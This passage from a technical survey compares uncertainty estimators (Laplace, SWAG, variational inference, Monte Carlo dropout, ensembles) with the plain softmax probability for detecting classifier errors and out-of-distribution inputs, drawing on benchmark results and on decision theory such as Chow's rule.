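where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. A Gaussian over the weights then gives a Gaussian over the logits, with the original logits as its mean and $J(x)^{\top}\Sigma J(x)$ as its covariance. The one-weight example is a special case, with $J=x$. Sampling whole sets of weights and running the original network can work worse, and one explanation is that the Gauss-Newton matrix describes the curvature of the linearised network instead of the original one. For the last layer alone the linear formula is exact.

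All of this can happen after training. The library from Daxberger and colleagues starts from a trained network, as does *laplax* (2025), a newer package for the JAX framework. But the developer must still choose the prior variance $\gamma^2$, which need not match the weight decay used in training. A larger value makes every prediction less certain. The developer can pick the value that gives the best probabilities on validation data, but Daxberger and colleagues cite earlier work in which this left the network overconfident on outliers. The suggested remedy was to include out-of-distribution examples in the tuning, which makes the size of the score depend partly on which examples the developer chooses.

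### SWAG and mean-field variational inference

SWAG also fits a Gaussian to the weights, but it estimates the spread from the path of training instead of from the curvature. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue with stochastic gradient descent at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the low-loss region. About once per epoch (one pass through the training data) the algorithm records the weights. It updates a running mean $\bar\theta$ and the variance of each weight, $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$, and keeps the last $K$ deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. The resulting approximation is

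$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\bar\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}\hat D\hat D^{\top}\right)$$

The second term captures directions in which many weights move together, which a diagonal covariance would miss. To predict, SWAG samples several sets of weights, runs the network with each one and averages the probabilities. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations with statistics from the training data, and SWAG must recompute those statistics for each sampled set of weights.

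SWAG is based on the theory that, under certain conditions, the path of gradient descent samples from the posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that deep networks do not meet those conditions. They defend the method empirically, because its Gaussian closely matched the shape of the posterior in the directions they plotted.

Mean-field variational inference learns the Gaussian during training. Every weight gets two trainable numbers, a mean and a variance, and the method treats the weights as independent. Each training step samples a set of weights and adjusts the means and variances to minimise

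$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where $q$ is the Gaussian and $p(\theta)$ is the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it stops the variances from shrinking to zero. Minimising the sum brings $q$ as close to the posterior as independent Gaussians allow, as measured by this divergence. In practice, researchers often change the balance. Daxberger and colleagues, for example, multiplied the second term by 0.1 in their comparison, which favours fitting the data and so pushes towards smaller variances.

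Maddox and colleagues note that variational methods are hard to train on large architectures. More fundamentally, a single Gaussian from a variational method, SWAG or Laplace covers only one region of good weights, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can end up in different regions. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) argues that variational networks therefore systematically underestimate the uncertainty that comes from qualitatively different solutions. Daxberger and colleagues accept this limit but argue from their own experiments that it may matter less in practice than it seems. Fitting a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble combines the two approaches.

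### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random subset of a layer's units to zero, so the network can't rely on any single unit. Developers normally turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The network processes the same input $T$ times, dropping a new random subset of units each time, and the average of the $T$ outputs is the prediction. The method stores only one set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for some of their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

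In one demonstration, they trained a small network on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer, then showed it an image of the digit 1 rotated in 12 steps. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax outputs from 100 passes spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could therefore give the wrong digit a high probability, and the instability of that probability was visible only by comparing several passes.

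The Bayesian argument for this procedure treats it as variational inference. Under $q$, each column of a weight matrix randomly takes either its learned value or zero, instead of following a Gaussian. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between this $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that defines a distribution over functions. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout already has an approximate posterior and only needs to sample from it.

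Critics doubt that the spread of these samples measures a lack of knowledge. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) summarises Ian Osband's objection that dropout estimates risk (the randomness in outcomes), not uncertainty about the model. If we train the network in the one-weight example with dropout on its only input and no weight decay, it outputs 0.9 at $x=1$ when the input is present, because nine in ten labels are 1. When the input is missing, the logit is 0 and the output is 0.5. Both outputs are the same whether the training set has 100 or 10,000 examples, as long as the proportions are the same.

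| Mutual information at $x=1$, in nats | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Laplace score falls about tenfold when the amount of data grows tenfold. Jain and Bates prove that the exact Bayesian mutual information shrinks at this rate in large samples if the model is correct and well behaved. The dropout score depends on the dropout rate and not on the amount of data.

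The dropout rate alone does not determine how much the output varies between passes. The dropout loss rises with this variation, and real networks have many units, so training can find weights that reduce it. In a regression on atmospheric carbon dioxide, Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found that the uncertainty differed early in training but was almost the same at the end. However, the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that the results were unstable when the dropout rate, training length or network size changed. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) concludes that the approximation fits the posterior of the original model poorly and is "essentially non-Bayesian".

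Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that if the dropout rate isn't tuned to the training data, it is more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights than as an approximation to a posterior, because any sensible approximation has to depend on that data. The ensemble interpretation may be enough for failure detection, which depends on how the inputs are ranked. The objection matters more when the score is read as the amount of knowledge that more data would add.

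### From several predictions to one score

Each of these methods can produce a set of probability vectors, and the same set can yield several scores. Four are common:

- One minus the maximum of the averaged probabilities, which is the softmax baseline applied to the average.
- The entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures total uncertainty.
- The mutual information, which measures disagreement.
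- The variance of the predicted class's probability across the vectors, which also measures disagreement.

They can rank inputs differently even with only two members and three classes.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | One minus maximum | Entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | **0.50** | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | **0.95** | 0 | 0 |
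| C | (0.95, 0.05, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | 0.25 | 0.56 | **0.12** | **0.04** |

A detector that can reject only one of the three inputs would reject A if it used the maximum probability, B if it used entropy, and C if it used mutual information or variance. The maximum probability depends only on the most likely class, while entropy also rises when the remaining probability is spread over more classes. Mutual information and variance measure disagreement between members, so they do not include uncertainty that the members share. With two classes, the maximum probability and entropy always rank inputs in the same order.

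The choice of how to reduce a method's output to a single score can matter as much as the choice of method. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tests 19 methods with up to 14 ways of computing the score. It reports that the score proposed by a method's inventors does not always behave as expected and can limit the method's performance. Even for detecting out-of-distribution images, where theory favours measures of disagreement, another score often worked best. On that task, the best method with a second-order distribution was the Shallow Ensemble, a single network with several output layers. Its performance fell to that of an ordinary network when it was scored using the standard decomposition into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

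A published result for "deep ensembles" therefore depends on both the ensemble and the score computed from it. An ensemble scored by the maximum of its averaged probabilities may beat a single network because those probabilities are better, without the disagreement between members contributing directly.

The method also affects which scores are easy to compute. The probit formula for the Laplace approximation gives only an averaged probability vector, which is enough to compute the maximum probability and the entropy. Mutual information requires samples from the Gaussian over the logits. Drawing them takes little compute because the network runs only once, and Daxberger and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 20%.

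### What each method costs

Dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses it, but it needs many passes per prediction. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, without making the user wait longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a device with limited resources may not be able to do this. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run only once per prediction.

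The overhead of the Laplace approximation depends on the version. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists it with ensembles and dropout among the methods that are hard to use with large pretrained models, in its case because the Hessian is computationally demanding. Daxberger and colleagues measured a negligible overhead, but only for the last layer. Even there, the output factor of the curvature grows with the square of the number of outputs. With 1,000 image classes, it has a million entries. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, it would have ten billion.

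The methods also differ in whether they can change the predicted class, which would make failure AUROC an unfair comparison. Laplace doesn't change the weights, but the probit formula can change which class is most likely, though only when there are more than two classes. It shrinks each logit according to that logit's variance, so logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 10 and 1 become 1.35 and 2.12, which reverses their order. In the experiments by Daxberger and colleagues, however, Laplace kept the original network's accuracy.

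Most of the memory figures below come from their measurements on a small residual network for CIFAR-10. They did not measure dropout, but dropout stores the same weights as a single network. The SWAG figure is based on 40 stored copies of the weights.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Memory | Does the original prediction change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | One run | One pass | 11 MB | No |
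| Deep ensemble, five members | Five runs | Five passes | 55 MB | Yes, to an average over five networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | $T$ passes, often 10 or more | 11 MB | Yes, to an average over $T$ passes |
| Laplace, last layer with KFAC | One run, then a curvature calculation on the training data | One pass and a small correction | 12 MB | The probabilities change, and occasionally the class |
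| SWAG | Almost twice one run | More than ten times one pass, with 30 samples | 440 MB | Yes, to an average over sampled networks |
| Mean-field variational inference | One slower run with a different loss | One pass per sample | 22 MB | Yes, because training produces a different network |

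## Do these estimators catch more errors than the softmax probability?

Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian approximations need more computation than a single network's softmax probability, and they improve failure detection only if their scores separate errors from correct predictions better. Large comparisons have mostly found small differences, and in a few tests the method that needed more computation did much worse.

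Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline and hoped that later research would surpass it. They already had a method that beat it on some but not all tasks. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to surpass. Many new scores had appeared by then, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that they came from separate fields, each with its own metrics and baselines. For example, no one had compared ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor, although all three train a network to output a confidence score.

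### FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from these fields on the same benchmark, FD-Shifts. It covers six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, BREEDS, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs from camera traps) and CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue). Each network classified new images similar to its training data, then images that differed in some way. For the CIFAR datasets, the differences included 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Other tests used new varieties of a known class, or classes the network had never seen.

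The researchers used a fairly small convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and usually averaged results over five training runs. For dropout, they ran 50 passes per image. The benchmark didn't include deep ensembles or the Laplace approximation, so it doesn't show how those two compare with softmax.

These are the AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, for the convolutional network on images similar to its training data. Lower is better.

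| Dataset | Softmax | Dropout, mean softmax | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |

The dropout average has a lower AURC (the error rate on kept predictions, averaged over all coverages) than plain softmax on all six datasets. On iWildCam, AURC falls from 6.2% to 5.3%. Jaeger and colleagues count both the plain probability and the dropout average as softmax baselines, so their headline result, that no method from the literature beat a simple softmax baseline, is about more elaborate scores. The first two columns of numbers are the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to use dropout at all.

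Mutual information did worse than the dropout average on every dataset, although both came from the same 50 passes. It beat plain softmax only on iWildCam and CAMELYON. (Some errors come from ambiguous images, which is one reason to expect a score of total uncertainty to do better.)

Jaeger and colleagues found that dropout made the classifier more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AURC falls when either accuracy or error detection improves, so dropout's lower AURC may come from the accuracy gain alone.

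Under distribution shift, the results are much less consistent.

| Shifted test images | Network | Softmax | Dropout, mean softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Convolutional | 93.0 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Transformer | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| iWildCam, new classes | Convolutional | 217 | 180 |
| iWildCam, new classes | Transformer | 267 | 163 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | Convolutional | 175 | 173 |
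| BREEDS, new subclasses | Transformer | 105 | 108 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | Convolutional | 143 | 151 |
| CAMELYON, new hospitals | Transformer | 62.5 | 304 |

Dropout helped both networks when iWildCam contained unknown animals. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it helped the convolutional network but nearly doubled the transformer's AURC. The worst case was the transformer on CAMELYON images from new hospitals, where the average error rate on kept predictions was 30% with dropout and 6% with softmax. All five dropout scores in the benchmark had an AURC between 304 and 350 in this case, so the dropout network's predictions are probably the cause, rather than the formula that turns them into a score.

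On tissue images like those in training, the transformer had a slightly better AURC with dropout than with softmax (0.05 against 0.09). A developer who validated only on such images would have chosen dropout and then had nearly five times the AURC at a new hospital.

FD-Shifts also shows how a published advantage can depend on the metric. ConfidNet is a small additional network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its inventors reported a better failure AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result. But the dropout classifier made fewer errors, and its AURC was lower on both datasets, very slightly on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and by more on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7). On iWildCam, ConfidNet's AURC was 143, more than twice that of plain softmax.

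Rounding can distort the softmax baseline. The 32-bit rounding that lowered the failure AUROC of the vision transformer's softmax score on CIFAR-10 also raised its AURC, where lower is better, from 0.95 to 3.48. Dropout scored 0.86, about a tenth better than the correct baseline, but it would have looked four times better if someone had rounded only the baseline's scores. Rounding made almost no difference to the convolutional network's results because that network was less confident.

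### Ensembles, Laplace and SWAG on medical images

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested the methods that FD-Shifts left out. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They used ensembles of three members, the last-layer version of Laplace with Kronecker factors, and 10 passes per image each for SWAG and dropout.

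They measured failure AUROC and the share of errors that a detector misses when it rejects 20% of correct predictions. They avoided AURC because it also rewards an ensemble for being more accurate than one network. FD-Shifts took the opposite approach, so together the two studies cover both ways of scoring a method that changes the classifier.

No method consistently beat the softmax probability across the six datasets. The result was the same with two other network architectures, though those tests excluded SWAG and two other methods that required a lot of compute to retrain.

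They also trained every network with dropout and left it on at prediction time only for the dropout score. In some earlier work, including the original SWAG experiments, the softmax baseline came from a network trained without dropout. Training with dropout is a form of regularisation that can improve a network by itself, so an advantage for the uncertainty score in such a comparison may come from training. When all networks were trained with dropout, leaving it on at prediction time changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on the four multi-class datasets.

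The ensembles did improve the classifiers' accuracy. On the CT slices, it rose from 90.2% to 92.1%, which cut errors per 1,000 images from 98 to 79. If a detector caught 70% of the errors in both cases, about 24 silent failures would remain instead of 29, so patients would benefit even though error detection is no better. On breast ultrasound scans, however, the ensembles were only 0.2 points more accurate than a single network, while SWAG gained 5.2 points.

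The ultrasound dataset is too small to settle much about error detection. A fifth of its 780 images were for testing, so a network with 74% accuracy makes only about 40 errors. The retina dataset has more than 42,000 test images, so its results deserve more weight.

The softmax probability was clearly better than chance, with a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but it is not a good detector. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, all the scores missed a large share of errors on most datasets.

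### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared nineteen methods, but ran only eighteen on ImageNet because the other had memory and stability problems at that size. They started each method from the same kind of pretrained 50-layer residual network, trained it for 50 epochs, tuned its settings and repeated the training with five random seeds. The study took a year and a half of GPU time.

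The setup favoured methods that produce several predictions, because the researchers reported only the best of the fourteen ways of computing the score for each of them. Even so, most methods had a failure AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, a typical method orders at most about 14 more pairs correctly than softmax does, and some order fewer correctly. Newer methods were no better than deep ensembles or dropout. Two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better, but their predictions were less accurate.

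In a second test, each system abstained on its most uncertain images, and the researchers averaged its accuracy on the rest over all abstention rates. Only a few methods beat the plain network, and all but one scored above 0.91. The exception was based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. This method was the best at detecting the type of corruption it had trained on, but it could not separate right predictions from wrong ones on normal images.

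Mucsányi and colleagues describe this abstention task as saturated, and the methods do perform almost equally well. But methods can have similar scores and still have room to improve. A network with the baseline's accuracy of 78.5% would score about 0.975 if it ranked its errors perfectly, and 0.785 if it ranked them at random.

The study also tested the scores on images corrupted at five levels of severity. At the strongest level, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but the failure AUROC stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. A stable AUROC does not make the system safe to use. If the clinic's detector kept its earlier detection and false-alarm rates while the classifier's accuracy fell to 25%, almost half of the released readings would be wrong.

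On CIFAR-10, by contrast, failure AUROC fell along with accuracy as the corruption grew. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much broader training images may explain the difference. The ranking of methods also often changed between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or lower on nine of thirteen tasks. A method that ranks first on CIFAR-10 may therefore be only average at a larger scale, but many papers still test error detection only on CIFAR-10.

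### The choice of network matters more

Most of these studies hold the network fixed and change the score, but *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 pretrained ImageNet networks and found large differences. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of ImageNet images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy at any coverage. Some of its errors must therefore have been among its most confident predictions, where a stricter threshold doesn't filter them out.

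FD-Shifts shows a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Replacing the convolutional network with the vision transformer lowered the AURC of plain softmax from 5.62 to 0.95, whereas adding dropout to the convolutional network lowered it only to 5.23. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's gain to its higher accuracy, 98.8% against 94.4%, because the two networks ranked their errors about equally well. The comparison favors the transformer, because it had pretrained on ImageNet and the convolutional networks were small. On iWildCam, however, the transformer was less accurate and had the higher AURC, 86.1 against 62.3.

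A developer with five times the computation available may therefore gain more from a better network than from five copies of the current one. However, none of these studies compared the two options using equal computation.

### Newer comparisons and their baselines

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report better scores. How much they show about softmax depends on what they compared the new score with.

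In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Their confidence score also uses visual features of each class, such as a camel's humps. It ranks these features by how well they match the image and is high if the top-ranked features all belong to the same class. They report that it lowered the false-positive rate on ImageNet by 3.7 points.

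That figure matches the gap between the new method and softmax on ordinary CLIP. But describing classes by their features also raised the classifier's accuracy from about 58% to 63%, so the fairer comparison is with softmax on a CLIP classifier that uses the same kind of descriptions.

| ImageNet, CLIP with a vision transformer | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, class names only | 58.37% | 79.44% | 72.91% |
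| Softmax, feature descriptions | 63.20% | 80.77% | 71.34% |
| New score, counting matches | 63.02% | 80.77% | 69.19% |
| New score, weighting matches by rank | 63.20% | 80.91% | 71.70% |

Against this stronger baseline, the better of the two AUROC values is only 0.14 points higher, and the 3.7-point reduction shrinks to 2.2 points. The variant with the best AUROC has a slightly worse false-positive rate than softmax. Most of the apparent improvement in AUROC came with the new descriptions, before anyone changed the score. (The study compares scores for an already trained model and doesn't test Bayesian estimators. Its "ensemble" averages over different wordings of the text, not over different networks.)

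*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) uses weaker baselines. It compares its own method with ten others, including dropout and SWAG, and reports an AURC of 0.129 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.157 for the strongest baseline. But its method classifies features from a network pretrained on more than a million ImageNet images, while the baselines are small convolutional networks trained from scratch. The method was also nearly four percentage points more accurate, so its uncertainty score may explain little of the difference in AURC. The ten baselines include neither a standard deep ensemble nor an unmodified softmax probability.

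Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, controlled for accuracy more carefully by computing six epistemic scores from the same set of predictions, so the classifier and its errors were identical for all six. They did this for deep ensembles, dropout and four other types of model, with ten independent runs of each. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy on kept images, averaged over all rejection rates, ranged from 0.976 to 0.982 across the six scores, and mutual information ranked fifth.

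Many of these differences were statistically significant but small. Wang and colleagues explain that different scores often reject almost the same images, and that an already accurate classifier leaves little room for improvement. Their main results compare epistemic scores only with one another, not with the maximum softmax probability.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) likewise leaves plain softmax out of its CIFAR-10 comparison of a five-member deep ensemble with a new single network. The ensemble was slightly better at detecting misclassifications, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 99.32% against 99.18%. These results may be less impressive than they sound, because this metric depends heavily on how common the positive class is. If correct predictions are the positive class, which seems likely given such high values, a random score would already get about 92.5%, the classifiers'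 accuracy.

### What the estimators improve

Ensembles have done well on measures other than error ranking. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout and a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture for each. The ensemble had the best overall accuracy and calibration. It was also the best at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, though that task doesn't test error detection. Dropout improved on the single network and used fewer resources than the ensemble.

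An older, larger-scale study, *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021), tested eight algorithms and six uncertainty measures on ImageNet. The two best options, both for classes in the training data and for classes outside it, were ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, a single network that learns to act like several networks at once. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from Mucsányi and colleagues, since a method can come first by a small margin.

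Better calibration helps when someone needs to read the confidence as a probability. On ImageNet, Laplace ranked errors only as well as softmax but had a much lower calibration error. Temperature scaling also had a much lower calibration error than softmax, and it needs no posterior. A developer who only wants calibrated probabilities on familiar data should try temperature scaling first.

The strongest reason to use an estimator is a tested gain on the kind of input the system will receive. In FD-Shifts, dropout improved the transformer's AURC on unknown iWildCam animals from 267 to 163, a far larger change than the typical difference on familiar images. But on tissue from new hospitals, dropout worsened the AURC of the same type of network from 62.5 to 304. Because dropout can help or hurt this much, a developer needs labelled examples of the expected shift before choosing it over softmax.

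## Which kind of uncertainty should an error detector measure?

In FD-Shifts, mutual information did worse than the averaged softmax probability on every dataset. Poor estimation could explain that, but even a perfectly estimated epistemic score can do worse, because it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which also makes a prediction more likely to be wrong.

### Chow's rule

The problem is older than deep learning. Chow (1957) treated the recognition of printed characters as a statistical decision and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described how the two rates trade off and the best rejection rule, which is to reject the inputs whose predictions have the highest expected loss. If all errors are equally bad, these are the inputs with the highest chance of error.

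At a given coverage, a detector is optimal only when every rejected input has at least as high a chance of error as every accepted one. If it rejects an input with a 10% chance of error and accepts one with a 40% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors among accepted inputs by 0.3 without changing coverage.

The reason for a possible error doesn't matter to this argument. Suppose the detector must reject half of 2,000 images, of which 1,000 are ambiguous and 1,000 are unfamiliar. The network has learned all it can about the ambiguous images, but their labels are so noisy that it still gets 40% of them wrong. The unfamiliar images have clear labels, and the network gets 10% of them wrong for lack of knowledge.

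| Rejected images | Errors among the 1,000 kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the ambiguous ones | 100 | 10% |
| A random half | 250 | 25% |
| All the unfamiliar ones | 400 | 40% |

Total uncertainty is 40% for the ambiguous images and 10% for the unfamiliar ones, so a detector that uses it gets the first row. Epistemic uncertainty is zero for the ambiguous images and 10% for the unfamiliar ones, so a perfect epistemic score gets the last row, which is worse than rejecting at random. (A perfect score here is one that makes full use of the training data. It can't identify which 100 of the unfamiliar images the network gets wrong, since that would require knowing their labels.)

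This helps to explain why the softmax baseline is hard to beat. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the uncertainty in a decision as the expected loss of the best action under the model's predictive distribution. This gives the variance for squared error and the entropy for the loss $-\log p$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, it gives one minus the maximum softmax probability. The baseline therefore estimates the quantity that Chow's rule needs, though possibly badly. If a network is much more overconfident on some kinds of input than on others, a threshold on its softmax probability no longer gives the best trade-off.

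Expected loss and chance of error can rank predictions differently when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 20 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A scan with a 3% chance of a tumour, labelled "healthy", has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. A scan with a 60% chance, labelled "tumour", has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The detector should reject the "healthy" scan first, even though that label is far more likely to be right.

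### Risk, Bayes risk and regret

Paplhám and colleagues put these quantities into one framework. For an input $x$, the risk $T(x)$ is the expected loss of the network's prediction, where the expectation runs over the true distribution of labels. The Bayes risk $A(x)$ is the expected loss of the best possible prediction. The regret is the difference:

$$E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$$

They treat $A$ as the true aleatoric uncertainty and $E$ as the true epistemic uncertainty. For an exact Bayesian predictor, mutual information equals the expected regret under log loss ($-\log p$), averaged over the model's posterior, so it estimates $E$.

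Regret under log loss can be large even when the predicted class is right. In one example, the true labels of an image split evenly between cat and dog, and the network predicts that same split. The Bayes risk is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. Another image is certainly a cat, and the network predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.55, so the Bayes risk is zero and the regret is 0.60 nats. A detector that ranks by this regret rejects the second image, which the network classified correctly, and keeps the first, where the predicted class has a 50% chance of being wrong.

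Someone might still want to limit both risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues therefore ask which inputs a system should accept to get the highest coverage while the average risk stays below one limit and the average regret below another. They prove that the best rule accepts an input if

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

The proof gives each limit a price. Accepting an input uses up some of the allowed risk, at price $\nu_r$, and some of the allowed regret, at price $\nu_\gamma$. It is worthwhile if $\nu_r T + \nu_\gamma E \le 1$. Since $T = A + E$, this becomes

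$$\nu_r A + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma) E \le 1$$

and rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the rule. Prices can't be negative, so the epistemic part never gets less weight than the aleatoric part. If there is no limit on regret, $\nu_\gamma = 0$ and the weights are equal, which is Chow's rule. If only regret matters, $\lambda = 1$ and the rule uses epistemic uncertainty alone.

In the example with 2,000 images, the ambiguous ones score $0.4(1-\lambda)$ and the unfamiliar ones score $0.1\lambda$. The unfamiliar images rank first only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8, which means counting an epistemic error more than four times as much as an aleatoric one. That weighting is unjustified for an ordinary failure detector, because a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whether or not a better network could have avoided it.

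The theorem applies to the true values of $A$ and $E$, which no deployed system has. It also assumes that inputs don't tie. Ties are common under right-or-wrong loss, and the best rule may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

### Out-of-distribution detection needs a density ratio

An out-of-distribution detector has to separate two sources of inputs. The best score for this is the ratio

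$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ood}}$ and $p_{\text{id}}$ are the probability densities of inputs from outside and inside the training distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, no other score catches more outliers at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio contains no labels, no loss and no network. Replacing the classifier with a better one would change its errors and leave this score exactly as it was.

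A model of normal inputs is also not enough to detect outliers optimally. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of outlier density to normal-input density rises with $x$, so the best detector flags large values and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that flags inputs with low density under the distribution of normal inputs also flags very negative values, which are almost never outliers, so it reaches only 0.86.

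Classifier uncertainty is a poor substitute for the ratio. Li and colleagues tested outlier detectors on 14 ImageNet networks, using scores based on the networks' logits, including the maximum softmax probability. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average.

Training for outlier detection can even cause failures. In outlier exposure, a network also trains on a set of outliers and learns to give every class the same probability on them. When Li and colleagues applied this method to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the network got better at detecting most sets of images from new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of the ten classes it knew fell by more than 10%. A benchmark that tests only outlier detection would show the improvement but not the additional errors.

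### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Regret depends on the true distribution of labels, but most datasets have only one label per image. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated the distribution of their answers as the true one. They evaluated 14 methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, last-layer Laplace and SWAG, on 18-layer residual networks with three random seeds each. Most of the networks came already trained from an existing benchmark. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores performed on each task.

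These are the rank correlations between the regret ranking and the other rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with the ranking by | Log loss | Right-or-wrong loss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection, similar images | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Out-of-distribution detection, very different images | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Choosing data to label | 0.18 | 0.05 |
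| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Two seeds ranked the methods by regret in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), so noise between training runs doesn't fully explain the low correlations under log loss. But with 14 methods, a correlation below 0.53 can't be distinguished from zero, so the exact values mean little. The correlations also depend on the loss and the data. On APPA-REAL, a set of faces with many age estimates per image, rankings by regret and by out-of-distribution detection correlated at 0.64 and 0.47.

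For failure detection, the most important comparison is between selective prediction under right-or-wrong loss and out-of-distribution detection. The rankings of methods on these two tasks correlated at 0.40 for similar images and 0.16 for very different ones. A method chosen for its out-of-distribution detection can be bad at the other tasks. For example, a method called DDU scores inputs by how unusual their internal features are. On eight further datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, it was the best on average at out-of-distribution detection but fourteenth out of 15 at identifying regret under log loss.

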